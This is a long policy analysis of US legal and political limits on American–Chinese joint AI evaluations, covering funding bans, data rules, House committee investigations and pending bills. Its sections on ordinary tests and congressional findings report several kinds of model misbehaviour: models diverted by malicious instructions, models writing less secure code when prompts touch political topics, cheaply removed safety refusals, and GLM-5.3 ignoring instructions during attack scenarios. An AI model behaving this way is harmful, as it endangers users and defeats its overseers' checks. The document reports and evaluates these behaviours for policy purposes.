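| Privately funded nonprofit | It can test Qwen with Alibaba and send it private EAR99 code without a licence |
| University with a Pentagon grant | It can't use the grant for research with Alibaba |
| Security company with a Pentagon contract | It probably can't rent Alibaba's servers for that contract |

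The nonprofit would still have to check that the code was not for Chinese military intelligence, as it would with any Chinese company.

Companies can challenge the designation in court. The Pentagon added the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec in the same update, citing ties to the Chinese army and the state agency for the defence industry. WuXi sued and won a preliminary injunction in August 2026, and the Pentagon has since removed it from the list. A university that relies on an old copy of the list could therefore reject a permitted partner or accept a prohibited one.

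### NSF's planned ban

NSF wants to adopt much of the Pentagon's policy. On 8 July 2026, it announced in *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* that it would prohibit collaboration with bodies on the government's restricted-party lists in projects it funds. Senior researchers would not be allowed to work with a listed body or its employees on those projects. During the grant, they also could not hold a position at a listed body or take its research money, even for an unrelated project.

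Under this policy, a professor with an NSF grant could still use private money to test GLM-5.3 with BAAI, provided the money didn't come from BAAI. The policy would prohibit the professor from holding an unpaid honorary post at BAAI, even if they never worked on a joint project.

NSF planned to start the ban in the 2027 fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2026, along with new general guidance on its grants. *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (AIBS, 2026) reports that NSF has since dropped provisions that rested solely on a broader White House proposal, which Congress has blocked until 11 December. On 4 December, *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) still described NSF's limits on foreign partnerships as a proposal, so universities don't yet have to comply with them.

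Many Chinese evaluators could remain eligible partners. DXY's *Many Chinese Universities Blacklisted* (2026), an article on a Chinese website for doctors, found that neither Tsinghua nor Peking University appeared on the relevant lists under its own name. Both are members of CnAISDA, the Chinese network of AI safety institutions. An American university would still need to check the laboratory it planned to work with, because a list can include part of a university without including the whole.

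The July letter also did not define its most important term, "research collaboration". The law firm Steptoe warned in *New NSF policy on collaborations with restricted entities raises significant compliance risks* that the term might include joint publications, sharing data or hosting a visiting scholar. Suppose an American team with an NSF grant and a BAAI team run ExploitBench separately, then compare scores on a call. The Americans could say that they only discussed published results, but NSF could reply that the teams had agreed beforehand on the model, settings and number of attempts, which looks much more like a joint study.

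Researchers and their institutions would have to certify compliance, and a reckless false certification can lead to penalties under the False Claims Act, according to Steptoe. The University of Kentucky's *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* put the university's NSF funding at $37.3 million in the 2026 fiscal year. An administrator with that much funding at stake has little reason to approve a small joint test whose legal status is unclear.

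Hu predicts that researchers will therefore avoid even Chinese partners who aren't on any list. Hu cites a report by the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, which found that joint US–Chinese papers fell by 20% between 2017 and 2024. The prediction is plausible, but the figure is weak evidence of these bans' effect because the fall came before them. The pandemic probably contributed to the fall.

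### NASA and NIST

The Wolf Amendment, which applies only to NASA, limits the use of grant funds for bilateral collaboration with China, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *OMB proposed changes*. Unlike the Pentagon's ban, it applies whether or not the Chinese partner is on a list. A university with a NASA grant to test AI models for spacecraft couldn't spend the money on a bilateral project with Tsinghua. The amendment has little effect on most AI evaluation, and it doesn't restrict CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department.

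CAISI's main difficulty is likely to be staff and visitors. In February 2026, staff at its parent agency, NIST, learned of new limits on foreign researchers. Boulder Reporting Lab's *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* (2026) described two-year limits on laboratory access for foreign graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, with a possible one-year extension. The acting director would have to approve every agreement personally. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) reported that, at a staff meeting, the head of one NIST laboratory had confirmed a three-year limit.

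NIST's first written message, on 6 March, seemed to contradict this. In an email quoted by Boulder Reporting Lab, the acting director told staff there was "no explicit ban on foreign national research associates from any country" and no mandatory time limit. But managers had already told researchers about the approval process in person, and NIST had scheduled researchers from countries it considered high risk, including China, for the first reviews. Some scientists said NIST was changing their agreements or that they had to find new laboratories.

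NIST based the changes partly on an internal research security framework. Boulder Reporting Lab found that in 2025 NIST added a risk matrix to the framework, covering joint research and affiliations with universities and military bodies in China and other countries of concern.

A Chinese engineer who wanted to spend six months at CAISI would therefore face no published ban but would probably need the director's approval. The partners could avoid the need for laboratory access by working remotely, since testing an open-weight model doesn't require a visit. CAISI might still have to put the partnership through a risk review.

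### Health, genetic and biometric data

Most AI tests contain no sensitive personal data. ExploitBench, for instance, consists of software flaws. But a test of medical advice might use real patient records, and a test of whether a model can fool a bank's identity check might use recordings of people's voices.

The Justice Department restricts the transfer of large amounts of data about Americans to China under Part 202 of Title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule took effect on 8 April 2025, according to CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*. It applies to Americans and American organisations that give access to this data to people or bodies affiliated with China or five other countries. It applies regardless of how an evaluator is funded, so a privately funded nonprofit has to comply too.

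The law firm Jackson Lewis lists the thresholds, which depend on the type of data:

| Data about Americans | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other 'omic data, such as measurements of proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Certain personal identifiers | 100,000 people |

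Occidental College's *DOJ Sensitive Data Rule* says the rule covers anonymised and encrypted data, so removing patients' names does not exempt a dataset. If an American nonprofit built a medical test from anonymised patient records and sold a copy to a laboratory in Shanghai, 12,000 records would exceed the threshold but 500 would not. Records of invented patients don't count towards the threshold because they don't describe real people.

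DOJ's *Title 28* defines "bulk" by adding up all transactions between the same two parties over the previous 12 months, so splitting the data into smaller batches doesn't help either. Sending the same laboratory 6,000 patients' records in March and another 5,000 in October would count as 11,000.

The definition of biometric identifiers covers only physical characteristics and behaviours "used to recognize or verify the identity of an individual", such as fingerprints and voice prints. Voice prints from a bank's identity check clearly fall within it, but recordings that test whether a model can transcribe different accents arguably do not.

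The rule mainly targets commercial dealings, such as selling data or licensing access to it. Two laboratories that exchange records without payment could argue that it doesn't cover them. That argument would be weaker if the Chinese side offered computing time or early access to a model in return, because the exchange would look commercial.

The rule also exempts official US government business and work under a federal grant or contract. CAISI could rely on this exemption, as could a university that built a medical AI test with a federal grant. Both would still have to follow privacy law and the terms on which they obtained the data. Those terms can be stricter than the Justice Department's thresholds. DXY reports that in April 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, barred institutions in China from its controlled-access databases. A test set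 drawn from one of these databases could be off limits to a Chinese partner even if it included very few people.

As with secret test items, the partners can avoid these limits if each keeps its own data and shares only the scores, not the full logs.

### Three American evaluators compared

The table shows how these limits apply to a nonprofit that takes no government money, a state university with federal grants, and CAISI:

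| Limit | Private nonprofit | State university | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF's disclosure rules and ban on malign talent programmes | No | Yes, if it has NSF grants | No |
| Pentagon's ban on research with listed bodies | No | On Pentagon-funded projects | No |
| NSF's planned ban | No | On NSF-funded projects, with wider limits on senior researchers' posts and funding | No |
| Wolf Amendment | No | On NASA-funded projects | No |
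| NIST's reviews of foreign researchers | No | Only for its researchers who work at NIST | Yes |
| Bulk-data rule | Yes | Yes, except for work under a federal grant or contract | Exempt for official business |

The nonprofit has the most freedom to work with a Chinese partner, including BAAI, as long as it follows the export rules and is careful with personal data. Most of the funding conditions don't affect CAISI because it doesn't apply for grants, but it needs the support of officials above it to start a partnership.

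The university can do much of the same work as the nonprofit if it keeps the project's money and staff time separate from its federal grants. If a graduate student paid by a Pentagon grant spends a week writing test code for a project with BAAI, the university has used Pentagon money on the collaboration. Even if the two are kept separate, the professor in charge will have to explain any co-authors from BAAI in Pentagon applications for the next five years.

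## Congressional investigations of ties to Chinese AI

A nonprofit that takes no federal money avoids most funding conditions, but Congress can still ask it to explain its work with a Chinese laboratory. The request would most likely come from the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (the Select Committee). The Select Committee can't fine anyone or forbid a project, but its inquiries are public and expensive to answer, and several American universities have ended Chinese partnerships after facing one.

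### What the Select Committee can do

The House set up the committee in January 2023 to investigate competition with China and recommend policy. An inquiry usually starts with a letter that asks questions and requests documents. The committee can also hold hearings, receive classified briefings and publish reports. If a recipient refuses to cooperate, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legally binding demand, as it did with three Chinese telecommunications companies in 2025. Knowingly giving false information to a congressional investigation is a crime, so even a voluntary reply needs careful checking.

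The House gave its Select Committee on China no power to approve bills. Members can introduce them, but other committees have to consider them. It also can't prosecute anyone or add an organization to the Entity List. It can refer evidence to the Justice Department or urge an agency to act, but either can decline. In December 2025, for example, its chairman, John Moolenaar, and other Republicans asked the Pentagon to name DeepSeek, WuXi and 15 other firms as Chinese military companies, according to the committee's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). The Pentagon added WuXi AppTec to its list six months later but has since removed it.

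### DeepSeek and the call for more testing

In April 2025 the committee published the results of an investigation of DeepSeek. It concluded that:

- DeepSeek's app sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned company.
- DeepSeek's chatbot suppresses or alters answers on politically sensitive subjects, in line with Chinese law.
- DeepSeek very probably copied American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.
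- DeepSeek appears to use Nvidia chips, reportedly including tens of thousands that now need a licence for export to China.

The evidence varied in strength. Security researchers had found code linking DeepSeek's login page to China Mobile, but the committee acknowledged that the extent of the data transfer was unconfirmed. The distillation finding relied heavily on American companies, including OpenAI, which can see who uses its models but also competes with DeepSeek. The chip figures came from an outside firm's estimates. The finding about altered answers matters most to an evaluator who runs the weights on an isolated machine, because the other findings concern the app or how DeepSeek built the model.

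The committee recommended a ban on federal purchases of Chinese AI models, but it also wanted the government to test them. In May 2025 Moolenaar and the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to the Commerce Secretary about the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. According to the House Select Committee on China's *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute's Role* (2025), they wanted the institute to assess the capabilities and weaknesses of the most advanced Chinese models, compare them with American ones, and help companies stop China from stealing their technology.

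CAISI published a comparison of DeepSeek's models and American models that autumn. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from a user's task. On a set of politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers as American models.

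In written questions after a June 2025 hearing, a committee member asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, how Congress could require or encourage safety evaluations of foreign AI systems. In reply, Clark (2025) described how Anthropic had assessed DeepSeek's R1 model.

An evaluator who tests a Chinese model without a Chinese partner is therefore doing what the committee asked for. A partnership with a Chinese institution fits less easily into the role that the May 2025 letter proposed for CAISI, because the lawmakers saw testing as a way to keep track of a rival. A Chinese laboratory might also hesitate to share its methods with an agency given that job.

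### The inquiry into Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash

By 2026 the committee was paying more attention to Chinese models inside American products. On 16 April it held a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Mahmood (2026), from the America First Policy Institute, hoped Congress would act decisively against what the testimony called China's illicit campaign to acquire American AI capabilities. Chan (2026), from the Brookings Institution, argued that Chinese policymakers were more interested in applying AI than in building artificial general intelligence. A week later the White House accused China of running "industrial-scale campaigns" to steal AI models. Moolenaar welcomed the statement and said the committee had reported similar findings that month (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*, 2026).

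On 29 April Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, opened a joint investigation with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In a late July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), they accepted that American companies might evaluate and use Chinese models for practical reasons, such as lower costs and easier customisation. They wanted safeguards suited to the risk, with the closest attention to sensitive uses.

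Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes what the committees learned:

| Company | Use of Chinese models |
|---|---|
| Airbnb | Runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day |
| Anysphere | Built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, on a model from Moonshot AI |
| DoorDash | Approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in uses that each cost at least $5,000 in computing |

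When the investigation opened, Moolenaar warned that Chinese AI companies could pass data they collected from Airbnb and Anysphere to the Chinese government. The committees later found that Airbnb ran Qwen on infrastructure in the United States and had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed a commercial agreement with one, which weakens the warning in Airbnb's case.

The Anysphere case supports a different concern, that customers may not know which model they are using. The public learned that Composer 2 was based on a Chinese model only after an independent developer identified it.

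The committees did not accuse the three companies of breaking the law, according to Bot Mutiny. They obtained a lot of internal material, including records of how the companies had evaluated the models. The committees could ask a university or nonprofit for similar records, which for a joint evaluation might include private test items, full logs and every email to the Chinese partner.

### The five findings and the recommendations

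The committees published their joint report on 20 November 2026, after holding closed meetings with federal agencies, companies and academic researchers and receiving classified briefings. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees examined whether American organisations had to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

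Their five findings were:

1. American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, but much of that use is hard to track. Chinese models accounted for 41% of a year's downloads from the leading public repository.
2. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. The top American open-weight model came tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese ones.
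3. Much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. US agencies had concluded that six leading Chinese developers ran large distillation campaigns.
4. Beijing promotes open-weight models to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and developers have begun to earn money from them. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.
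5. The risks are growing as the models improve, and the models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

The 41% figure shows that developers are interested in Chinese models, but it doesn't measure how much they use them. An engineer may download a model several times for a test and never put it in a product, or download it once and use it to serve millions of customers.

The committees made 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme, a standard for recording where models come from, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models (Smalley 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

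The ban could hinder the testing, because a university hired by an agency to evaluate Kimi K3 would be using a Chinese model in federal contract work. The committees propose a narrow waiver process, so the effect on evaluators would depend on whether waivers covered research and testing, as they do under the existing defence ban on DeepSeek.

### What ordinary tests may miss

The fifth finding matters most to evaluators because it suggests a Chinese model could pass the usual tests and still be unsafe. The committees cited independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned a politically sensitive subject.

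An ordinary coding test would probably miss this. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 programming tasks with neutral descriptions and finds security flaws in 10% of the answers. The rate might be 20% if the same tasks mentioned Tibet or Taiwan, but the evaluator would have to run both versions to find out. Even then, the comparison wouldn't show whether the difference was deliberate or a side effect of training the model to avoid these subjects.

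The committees also reported that Zhipu's newest model refused about 95% of the harmful requests in one assessment, but only 3% to 6% after modifications costing an estimated $4,400. An evaluator who tests only the unmodified model will therefore overestimate how well its safeguards work in practice. The same problem applies to American open-weight models, which users can also modify.

Longer tests can reveal behaviour that short questions don't. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions.

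Testing revealed all these problems, so the finding is a good argument for more varied tests but a weak one for avoiding Chinese models in research. It also suggests that joint evaluation has a limit, because a Chinese partner might be unwilling to run prompts about Taiwan or the Communist Party. The American side would need to run those alone.

### Zhipu and the Chinese military

The committees make their most serious allegation about a possible testing partner in their annex on Zhipu. People associated with the 1st Bureau of the People's Liberation Army Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The committees understood the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits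 indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

In American intelligence assessments, "moderate confidence" usually means that the information is credible and plausible but not well enough corroborated to justify high confidence. The visits would be consistent with either close cooperation or a sales meeting.

Sending private test code to Zhipu (Z.ai) already requires a licence, so the allegation changes little for that kind of work. It matters more for work with public material, because the limits on helping Chinese military intelligence also apply there. An American team that advised Z.ai on hacking tests would find it hard to claim that it had no reason to ask about the bureau. The annex doesn't prove that such advice would reach the military, but a careful team would consult a lawyer before giving it.

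The committees also cited Chinese military purchasing records:

- In October 2024 the military sought to run Zhipu's GLM models on an office network.
- In January 2026 it wanted servers for a command system that could run Qwen and DeepSeek.
- In July 2026 it specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

These records describe what the Chinese military wanted to buy, and the committees did not identify a live operation that used DeepSeek. The records also don't show that the developers helped, because an army can download open weights and run them on its own network, as companies such as Airbnb can. They are stronger evidence that the models are useful to the Chinese military than that the companies work for it.

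### The committees' case for scrutiny

Moolenaar and Garbarino compare Chinese AI to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen want to act earlier this time. They argue that AI is harder to trace than a radio on a cell tower, because developers can copy a model, rename it and build it into other products.

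The models are also becoming more dangerous. NIST called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations released so far. The House Homeland Security Committee points to South Korea, where an attacker breached several large banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October 2026. Public reports said the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

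A similar argument applies to joint evaluations. An American university can't easily find out whether its Chinese partner also works for the military, and the partner may be unable or unwilling to say. Congress can obtain classified information that the university can't. An evaluator who teaches a partner how to measure a model's hacking ability may also teach it how to get more of that ability out of the model. If the partner passes that knowledge to the military, nobody can take it back, so an inquiry is much more useful before the exchange than afterwards.

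The comparison with Huawei is less persuasive for testing itself, because an evaluator can delete a model when the test ends, while a telecom carrier depends on its network equipment for years. The lasting risk in joint testing comes from what the partners teach each other.

### The investigations of universities

The closest precedent for an evaluator is the committee's investigation of American universities' joint research with Chinese institutions. *CCP on the Quad*, which it published with the House education committee in September 2024, identified nearly 9,000 papers that drew on American defence or intelligence funding and had co-authors at Chinese institutions. It also examined institutes that American universities ran jointly with Chinese ones.

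Three universities withdrew from such institutes within a few months:

| University | Chinese partner | What the university did |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech | Tianjin University | Announced in September 2024 that it would leave their institute in Shenzhen |
| University of California, Berkeley | Tsinghua University | Began giving up its ownership of their Shenzhen institute in 2024 |
| University of Michigan | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Announced the end of their joint institute in January 2025 |

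Michigan ended its partnership about ten weeks after Moolenaar urged it to. Scrutiny probably mattered at the other two universities too, but they had other reasons as well. Georgia Tech said its partnership was no longer tenable because Tianjin University was on the Entity List, where it had been since 2020. Berkeley said it had started reconsidering its institute months earlier.

Berkeley also said its researchers openly shared the results of all their work. That could have kept the results outside the export rules, but it did not save the partnership. An evaluator working with Tsinghua using only public tests would rely on much the same defence.

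The committee has continued to press universities. In March 2025 Moolenaar asked six of them, including Carnegie Mellon, for information about their Chinese students in advanced science and technology programmes. That September the committee published another report on Pentagon-funded papers with Chinese co-authors, and urged the Pentagon to stop funding work with China's defence research institutions. Six months later the Pentagon extended its ban on such collaboration to organisations on 13 government lists. The timing doesn't prove that the committee caused the change, but it shows that universities can't dismiss its recommendations as non-binding.

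### How scrutiny can deter lawful work

Suppose a nonprofit with 20 employees works with the Shanghai AI Laboratory to run ExploitBench on GLM-5.3. The nonprofit shares only public material, and its lawyers have approved the project. The Select Committee then asks the nonprofit for all its contracts and correspondence with the laboratory.

The nonprofit has to pay lawyers to review thousands of emails. A donor who supports its other work may not want to appear in the correspondence. Board members may decide that one test isn't worth the trouble, and Chinese employees may worry about their next visa application. Any of these people may want the project to stop without thinking it is illegal. Other institutions may hear about the inquiry and never start a similar project.

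Publicity adds to the pressure because it can come before the recipient has answered. When the committees announced their letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, Moolenaar said the companies' decisions "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day" and that he looked forward to hearing from them.

It is hard to measure how much lawful work this prevents, since a project that nobody starts leaves no record. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers. That is good evidence that government scrutiny can frighten people who have done nothing wrong. But the survey took place in the winter of 2021–22, before the Select Committee existed, and mainly concerned the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that had led to prosecutions, which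 are more frightening than a letter from Congress.

Some evidence suggests that congressional scrutiny has done little to stop Americans from using or testing Chinese models on their own. Airbnb was still using Qwen when the committees finished their investigation, seven months after the company received their letter. CAISI and Irregular kept publishing tests of Chinese models throughout 2026.

Partnerships seem much more vulnerable to congressional pressure than the use of Chinese models. Airbnb saves money by using Qwen, so it has a reason to put up with an inquiry, while a university may gain only a paper from a joint test. A partnership also produces contracts, visits and emails that a committee can ask about. The three universities' withdrawals fit this explanation, though they involved whole institutes. A small project might attract less attention, but fewer people would be willing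 to defend it.

### Disagreement in Congress

On 18 September 2026, 29 House Democrats asked the administration to begin a sustained dialogue with China on AI safety. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) sets out their requests, including shared safety standards and a channel for emergencies. They also asked the administration to help American and Chinese AI researchers discuss safety and risks with each other. An evaluator could cite that request in defence of a joint project, though a dialogue may not involve shared testing.

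Five days later Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and 16 colleagues wrote to President Trump. According to the committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they asked for a formal agreement with China on developing, testing and using the most advanced models, and for technical ways to verify that both sides kept to it. Verification would be difficult unless the two countries' experts agreed on at least some test methods.

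After the November elections, Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, argued that the next Congress would need a continuing dialogue with China. *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes him as saying that the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do.

The two parties partly agree on this. Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, joined Moolenaar in asking for tests of Chinese models, and a member can want both tougher export controls and talks about accidents. Witnesses at the Select Committee's hearings have also disagreed with each other. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that some witnesses at a June 2026 hearing on Chinese economic espionage warned against broad anti-China measures.

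Republicans also differ in tone on China. The two chairmen released their joint report hours after Trump returned from meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where Trump had spoken warmly about China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. An American institution could therefore have the administration's support for a joint evaluation and still have to answer to a Republican-led committee. The Select Committee's mandate ends with the current Congress in January 2027, and the new House will decide whether to renew it.

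## Bills and proposed rules against Chinese AI

Members of Congress have proposed several limits on Chinese AI and on research with Chinese institutions. The Trump administration has also reportedly considered restricting companies' use of Chinese models. Most of these proposals would leave a privately funded joint evaluation lawful. The main exception is a bill by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, which would ban almost all AI research with Chinese universities.

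Suppose Tsinghua University and an American nonprofit that receives no federal money run ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 and publish a paper together. They share only public material, so they need no export licence today. The table shows how each proposal would affect them.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Could they publish the joint test? |
|---|---|---|
| No Adversarial AI Act | Federal agencies' purchase and use of Chinese AI | Yes |
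| Defence bill for fiscal 2027 | Some Pentagon research money | Yes |
| Reported limits on companies | Private use of Chinese models | Depends on the wording |
| Hawley's bill | Imports, exports, investment and joint research | Almost certainly not |
| SAFE Research Act | Federal awards to university researchers with certain Chinese ties | Yes, but the American authors could have trouble getting university grants later |
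| Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act | Federally funded research with blacklisted bodies | Yes |

None of these appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Government purchases

Senators Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the US Senate's *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) in June 2025. The House's *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) had four sponsors from both parties, including John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi.

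Under the Senate text, the council that reviews risky government suppliers would list AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Agency heads would then have to "review and consider" removing it from their systems. This duty is weaker than the one in the Homeland Security order on DeepSeek, because an agency could consider removing a product and still keep it. The bill contains no fines.

The bill is unclear about whether its list would include AI from private developers. The list would cover AI developed by a "foreign adversary", which the bill defines as a country. A separate term covers companies based in those countries and companies in which owners from those countries hold at least 20%. A literal reading might limit the list to AI made by governments, although the sponsors almost certainly want it to include DeepSeek.

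Under the bill, an agency head could approve exceptions for scientifically valid research and for "evaluation, training, testing, or analysis" after notifying the White House budget office and Congress. If the Commerce Department excluded GLM-5.3, CAISI could ask the Commerce Secretary for permission to keep testing it. The bill would not repeal the existing order on DeepSeek, which has no such exception.

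The House version was still in the Oversight Committee in June 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *No Adversarial AI Act*.

The annual defence bill is a more likely route into law, because Congress passes one every year. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version for fiscal 2027 (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). A later text, dated 8 December, would extend the existing limit on Pentagon money for fundamental research with certain academic institutions (US House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement* links that limit to the section 1286 list.

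The House also adopted two floor amendments that could affect evaluators, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*. One would stop the Pentagon from hiring companies that give advance notice of security flaws to entities based in countries of concern. If a security company found a new flaw in the Linux kernel during a joint test with a Chinese laboratory, it could lose Pentagon work for telling the laboratory before the public. The other amendment would bar certain foreign nationals, except permanent residents and authorised laboratory staff, from the non-public areas of national laboratories. Neither amendment will take effect unless the final act includes it.

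### Private companies' use of Chinese models

In July 2026 Engadget's *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (Cooper, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the government was unhappy about American companies' growing use of cheap Chinese models. No general restriction appears to have followed, and American companies were still using these models widely when two House committees published their joint report in November.

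The Commerce Department might already be able to impose a restriction under Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in 2019. The order lets the department block transactions in foreign adversaries' information and communications technology if the transactions pose an unacceptable risk to national security. The department used it in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, and in January 2025 to restrict Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars.

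The department's definition of a transaction includes using a technology, as well as buying or importing it, so running free model weights could count as one. A rule against all use of Chinese models would stop the nonprofit from running GLM-5.3, even if Tsinghua were not involved, unless the department made an exception for research. A narrower rule, such as one that stopped banks from using Qwen in customer support, would not affect the nonprofit's test.

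Supporters of a restriction can point to the House committees' findings about hidden flaws and undisclosed use of Chinese models. But a ban would make American companies pay more while their foreign competitors kept using the cheaper models.

### Hawley's bill

Senator Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* on 29 January 2025, soon after DeepSeek's success caused American technology stocks to fall sharply. The bill was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's overview.

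The bill would ban importing AI technology from China and exporting it to China, starting 180 days after enactment. It defines AI technology as anything that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities. It has no exemption for published material, so sending Tsinghua a copy of ExploitBench could become illegal. The Commerce Department would have 90 days to write regulations and might add an exemption, but the bill does not require one.

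The import ban could also stop American evaluators from getting the weights of new Chinese models. It has no exception for testing, even by CAISI. Evaluators could keep testing GLM-5.3, because copies are already in the United States, but they might be unable to get its successor.

The bill would also prohibit Americans from intentionally conducting AI research or development in China, for a Chinese institution, or "in collaboration with" one. The ban would cover every university, research institute and company organised under Chinese law, including those in Hong Kong and Macau, whether or not they are blacklisted.

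The bill defines research as "systematic study directed toward fuller scientific knowledge or understanding", which fits a benchmark study well. The nonprofit could still argue that measuring GLM-5.3 is not "research or development of" AI, because the test creates no new model. The bill would also ban transferring information about AI research directly to or from China, so emailing a table of scores to Tsinghua could become illegal.

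The penalties for illegal research would be severe:

- A fine of up to $100 million for an organisation, or $1 million for an individual.
- The loss of any federal licence, contract, grant or public benefit.
- Five years without federal financial assistance.
- A possible civil suit by the government for three times its losses, with further fines.

Under existing export-control penalties, anyone who wilfully violates the import or export ban could also go to prison. The bill would add illegal research to the list of aggravated felonies in immigration law, so a Chinese-born scientist with permanent residency could face deportation if convicted for a joint test.

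In *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, the senator's office argued that economic superiority requires "cutting China off from American ingenuity". A broad ban would also reduce the risk of know-how reaching the Chinese military through a research partner, and would be simpler to follow and enforce than rules that depend on the item and the recipient.

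*The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) warns that the bill could stifle innovation and weaken American technical dominance. The bill's broad definitions support this concern. AI would include any software that "uses computation as whole or part of a system to determine outcomes", which could cover a spreadsheet that calculates exam grades. American researchers would also lose access to useful Chinese work, while Chinese developers could still read papers that Americans publish openly.

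Hawley's office describes the research ban as a limit on American companies that work in China or with Chinese companies. The bill's text also covers American universities, nonprofits and individuals, as well as Chinese universities.

### Limits on federal research money

Moolenaar's proposals would withhold federal money from some researchers with Chinese ties, but would not make the research a crime. In August 2025 he offered the SAFE Research Act as an amendment to the fiscal 2026 defence bill. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025) would have barred agencies from funding university researchers if they or their collaborators had ties to a "hostile foreign entity", either currently or in the previous five years. Ties that ended within 90 days of enactment were exempt. It would also have denied Pentagon money to universities that kept partnerships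 with these entities. Agencies could have waived either ban in the interests of national security.

An institution could count as hostile if it was on one of 12 government lists. An unlisted institution could also qualify if it was subject to the Chinese government's influence and supported activities such as cyber operations or the development of critical technologies. Tsinghua could easily have met this second test.

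The nonprofit could still have published its paper with Tsinghua, because the ban applied only to awards to university researchers. But if one of its engineers had become a professor two years later, the collaboration could have made that engineer ineligible for a federal science grant.

The Select Committee on China's *In New Report, Moolenaar and Walberg Identify More University Partnerships* (2025) announces a report on joint institutes and quotes Moolenaar as saying that universities should never be a "pipeline" for the Chinese Communist Party's military ambitions. Looking beyond official lists makes sense for preventing this, because the government can take a long time to list an institution, as the delay over DeepSeek's listing shows.

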